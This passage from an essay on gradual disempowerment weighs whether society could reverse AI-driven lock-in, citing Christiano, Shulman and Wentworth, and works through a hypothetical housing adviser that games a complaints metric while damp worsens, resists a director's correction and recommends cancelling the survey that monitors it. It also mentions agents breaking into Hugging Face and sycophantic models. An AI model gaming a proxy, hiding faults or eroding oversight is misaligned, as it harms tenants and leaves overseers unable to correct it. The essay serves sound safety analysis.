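Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained from trading land to the British for guns and tools, and a tribe without guns risked destruction by its neighbours. Once the settlers were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872, about a century after the British arrived, the Māori had permanently lost much of their influence over the country's future. They knew what the earlier arrangement had been like but could no longer restore it.

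Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Clarke's essay for a newsletter, thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Christiano has since similarly called misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. If they are right, stored versions help most with one of the less important mechanisms.

### Whether people would reverse the damage

Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, doubted that the world of Part I could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and that people and AI together would largely reverse damage such as the manipulation caused by Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse things, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He allowed that AI systems might take over some countries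 while people kept control of others.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues similarly that developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years during the slow decline, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If the systems were aligned well enough, they would make progress that would build on itself. It adds that slow problems give people time to study them and respond, with help from powerful AI, and concludes that researchers could leave much of this work until later.

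A commenter called SoerenMind replied to Shulman that an AI which is only roughly aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The most plausible way round this is for the AI to produce solutions that people can check. But if people could check them, supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway, and there would be less to worry about.

Wentworth illustrates the difficulty of checking with a medieval lord whose enemy has discovered gunpowder. One adviser says the enemy's powder will explode. Another says the enemy is performing a ceremony to see the lord's defences from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which of them is right, even if he lets them argue. Saved versions of his advisers would give him a little more evidence, since he could ask whether last year's adviser agreed with this year's.

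People may also not want to hear about the danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the strongest case for the paper it criticises by imagining a society in which most people prefer AI that plays down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status, while those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The author found this more convincing than expected. A small example came in August 2025, when customers successfully demanded the return of GPT-4o, which OpenAI's own tests had found more sycophantic than its replacement.

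Jedlička thinks that the gradual stories leave out too much of how societies behave. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes small harms building up to a collapse, every feedback loop makes things worse. Nobody organises, resists or changes their mind on a scale that matters, though people in real societies do, often because of what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is taking control could provoke people into stopping it, or into a conflict that nobody intended, so the path could branch or reverse.

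This is a fair criticism of stories that present one path as the natural one. Christiano includes movements for reform, but expects them to be badly directed. OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke into Hugging Face are some evidence for Jedlička's view, though the September pause ended after 11 days. Protest doesn't always push towards correction, as the demands for GPT-4o's return showed.

### What the rollbacks of 2023 and 2025 prove

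Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each released a product with a fault that their own tests had missed, and each contained the fault within about a week of the first public complaints. That looks like evidence that society can correct AI even when testing fails, because users will notice faults that testers miss.

Wentworth's essay provides an answer, although he wrote it before any of these episodes. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He expects humanity to survive if AI problems can be handled this way, so he thinks researchers should worry about the cases where the method fails. It often fails because nobody sees the problem. In one of his examples, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on her dashboard. They stop the software from reporting errors, and it fails silently. The invented coding assistant learned from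 its customers to suppress error reports in the same way.

The three episodes can't show how common such faults are, because people can only count faults that somebody noticed. Suppose that eight loud faults appear in a few years and developers correct each within a week. The record would be eight corrections out of eight, whether there were also two quiet faults or two hundred. The GPT-4o case is a rare example of both kinds. OpenAI withdrew HH, which was absurdly flattering, in less than a week and went back to GG, which was more mildly flattering and stayed in service for months.

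Corrections may even make the remaining faults harder to notice. Wentworth argues that training on people's reactions fixes some problems and hides others, since it rewards whatever people overlook. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Christiano's essay, gave the example of an AI that has to reduce crime. It first makes the forms for reporting crime longer, and people soon see what it is doing. They would have to catch and patch it many times before it found a method they didn't notice. Hobson found this reassuring, because the patching would slow the spread of AI and people could still switch it off. But in his example, the patches would also leave only the methods people don't notice.

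One objection to Wentworth is that large organisations have always hidden their problems, and humanity has survived. He replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with 20th-century technology. His reply explains why the stakes are rising, but it doesn't show that AI's faults will stay hidden longer than those of companies did.

The episodes are good evidence that developers can quickly correct an embarrassing fault when they lose little by reverting. They are weak evidence that developers can correct faults that are hard to notice, and weaker still for systems that an economy can't do without. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and work carefully towards one that always does, but it says that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably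 fail.

### An adviser that learns to reduce complaints

Suppose a public agency manages 50,000 rented homes in 20 districts. It installs an AI adviser that reads tenants' reports of damp, recommends an inspection or a letter, and drafts the agency's replies. Complaints are easy to count, so the supplier trains the adviser to reduce them. An independent survey also measures damp in a sample of homes every year, but nobody compares its results with the number of complaints.

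| Year | Complaints per 1,000 homes | Homes with serious damp per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adviser | 60 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 72 |
| 2 | 42 | 74 |
| 3 | 34 | 82 |
| 4 | 27 | 94 |
| 5 | 21 | 109 |

In the first year the adviser sends inspectors to the worst homes sooner, and both figures fall. Then it finds cheaper ways to prevent complaints, such as a friendly phone call on the same day or a letter advising the tenant to open the windows. These look like good service, but they don't repair the homes.

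Suppose first that the supplier releases one version a year. It trains each new version on the previous year's results and installs it in all 20 districts on the same day in January. At the end of year 2, damp has risen by only two homes per 1,000, which could be chance. At the end of year 3, the survey shows a clear rise, and the agency's director has to approve version 4. This is the best moment to roll back. She could refuse version 4, reinstall version 1 and ask the supplier to train on the survey instead of on complaints. The inspectors still work for the agency, so they could act on version 1's advice the next day.

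If she approves it, she can still find the fault in year 5. An auditor gives versions 1 and 5 the same 500 recent reports. Version 1 recommends inspecting 400 homes, and version 5 recommends inspecting only 190 of the same homes. Inspectors visit the 210 homes that version 5 left out and find serious damp in 150. These findings settle any honest disagreement about whether the adviser has got worse.

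By then, however, the agency has cut its inspectors from 40 to 12 because complaints were falling. It can reinstall version 1 in a day, but version 1 keeps recommending inspections that nobody is free to carry out. Tenants wait months for visits and complain more. The director, whose bosses judge her by the number of complaints, now has a reason to bring back version 5. She can still stay with version 1, but she has to hire and train inspectors and accept high complaint figures for perhaps two years.

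Suppose that each district has its own adviser, which learns from tenants' reactions every day, and that the averages in the table stay the same. In five districts, strong tenants' associations keep complaining until the walls are dry, so the advisers there go on learning that inspections work. In year 3, 61 homes per 1,000 in those districts have serious damp, compared with 89 in the other fifteen. An auditor who breaks the survey down by district can see the difference without a stored version of any adviser. She can then give the same report to two advisers and get different advice. With yearly versions, all the districts have the same adviser, so she would have to compare it with an older one.

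The agency could therefore find the fault in year 3 in either case. But with continual learning there is no January release for the director to approve, so the drift continues until somebody decides to stop it. If the supplier kept the original model, it can reset all 20 advisers in a day, but they will lose whatever they have learned about local roofs and pipes. If it didn't, the best substitute is an adviser from one of the five good districts, which may suit the other districts badly.

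Turning back is also harder while the advisers are still learning. Suppose that the director orders more inspections in year 5 and lets the advisers keep learning. The inspections cause long waits, complaints rise, and within weeks the advisers learn from the complaints to recommend fewer inspections. They don't intend to resist her, but the effect is the opposition that Clarke describes. A fixed version would give the same advice until January, so she would have most of a year to see whether the homes were getting drier. The next version would learn the same lesson from that year's complaints unless the supplier had changed what the advisers are trained on.

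In year 8, on the adviser's recommendation, the agency cancels the survey to save money, and the last inspectors leave. The supplier may still have every version, or a snapshot from every day, and an auditor could still show that the advice has changed. But the agency can no longer find out which homes are damp. It can recover only with outside help, such as a ministry sending its own inspectors. In Christiano's story, the ministry has the same kind of adviser, and its figures look good too.
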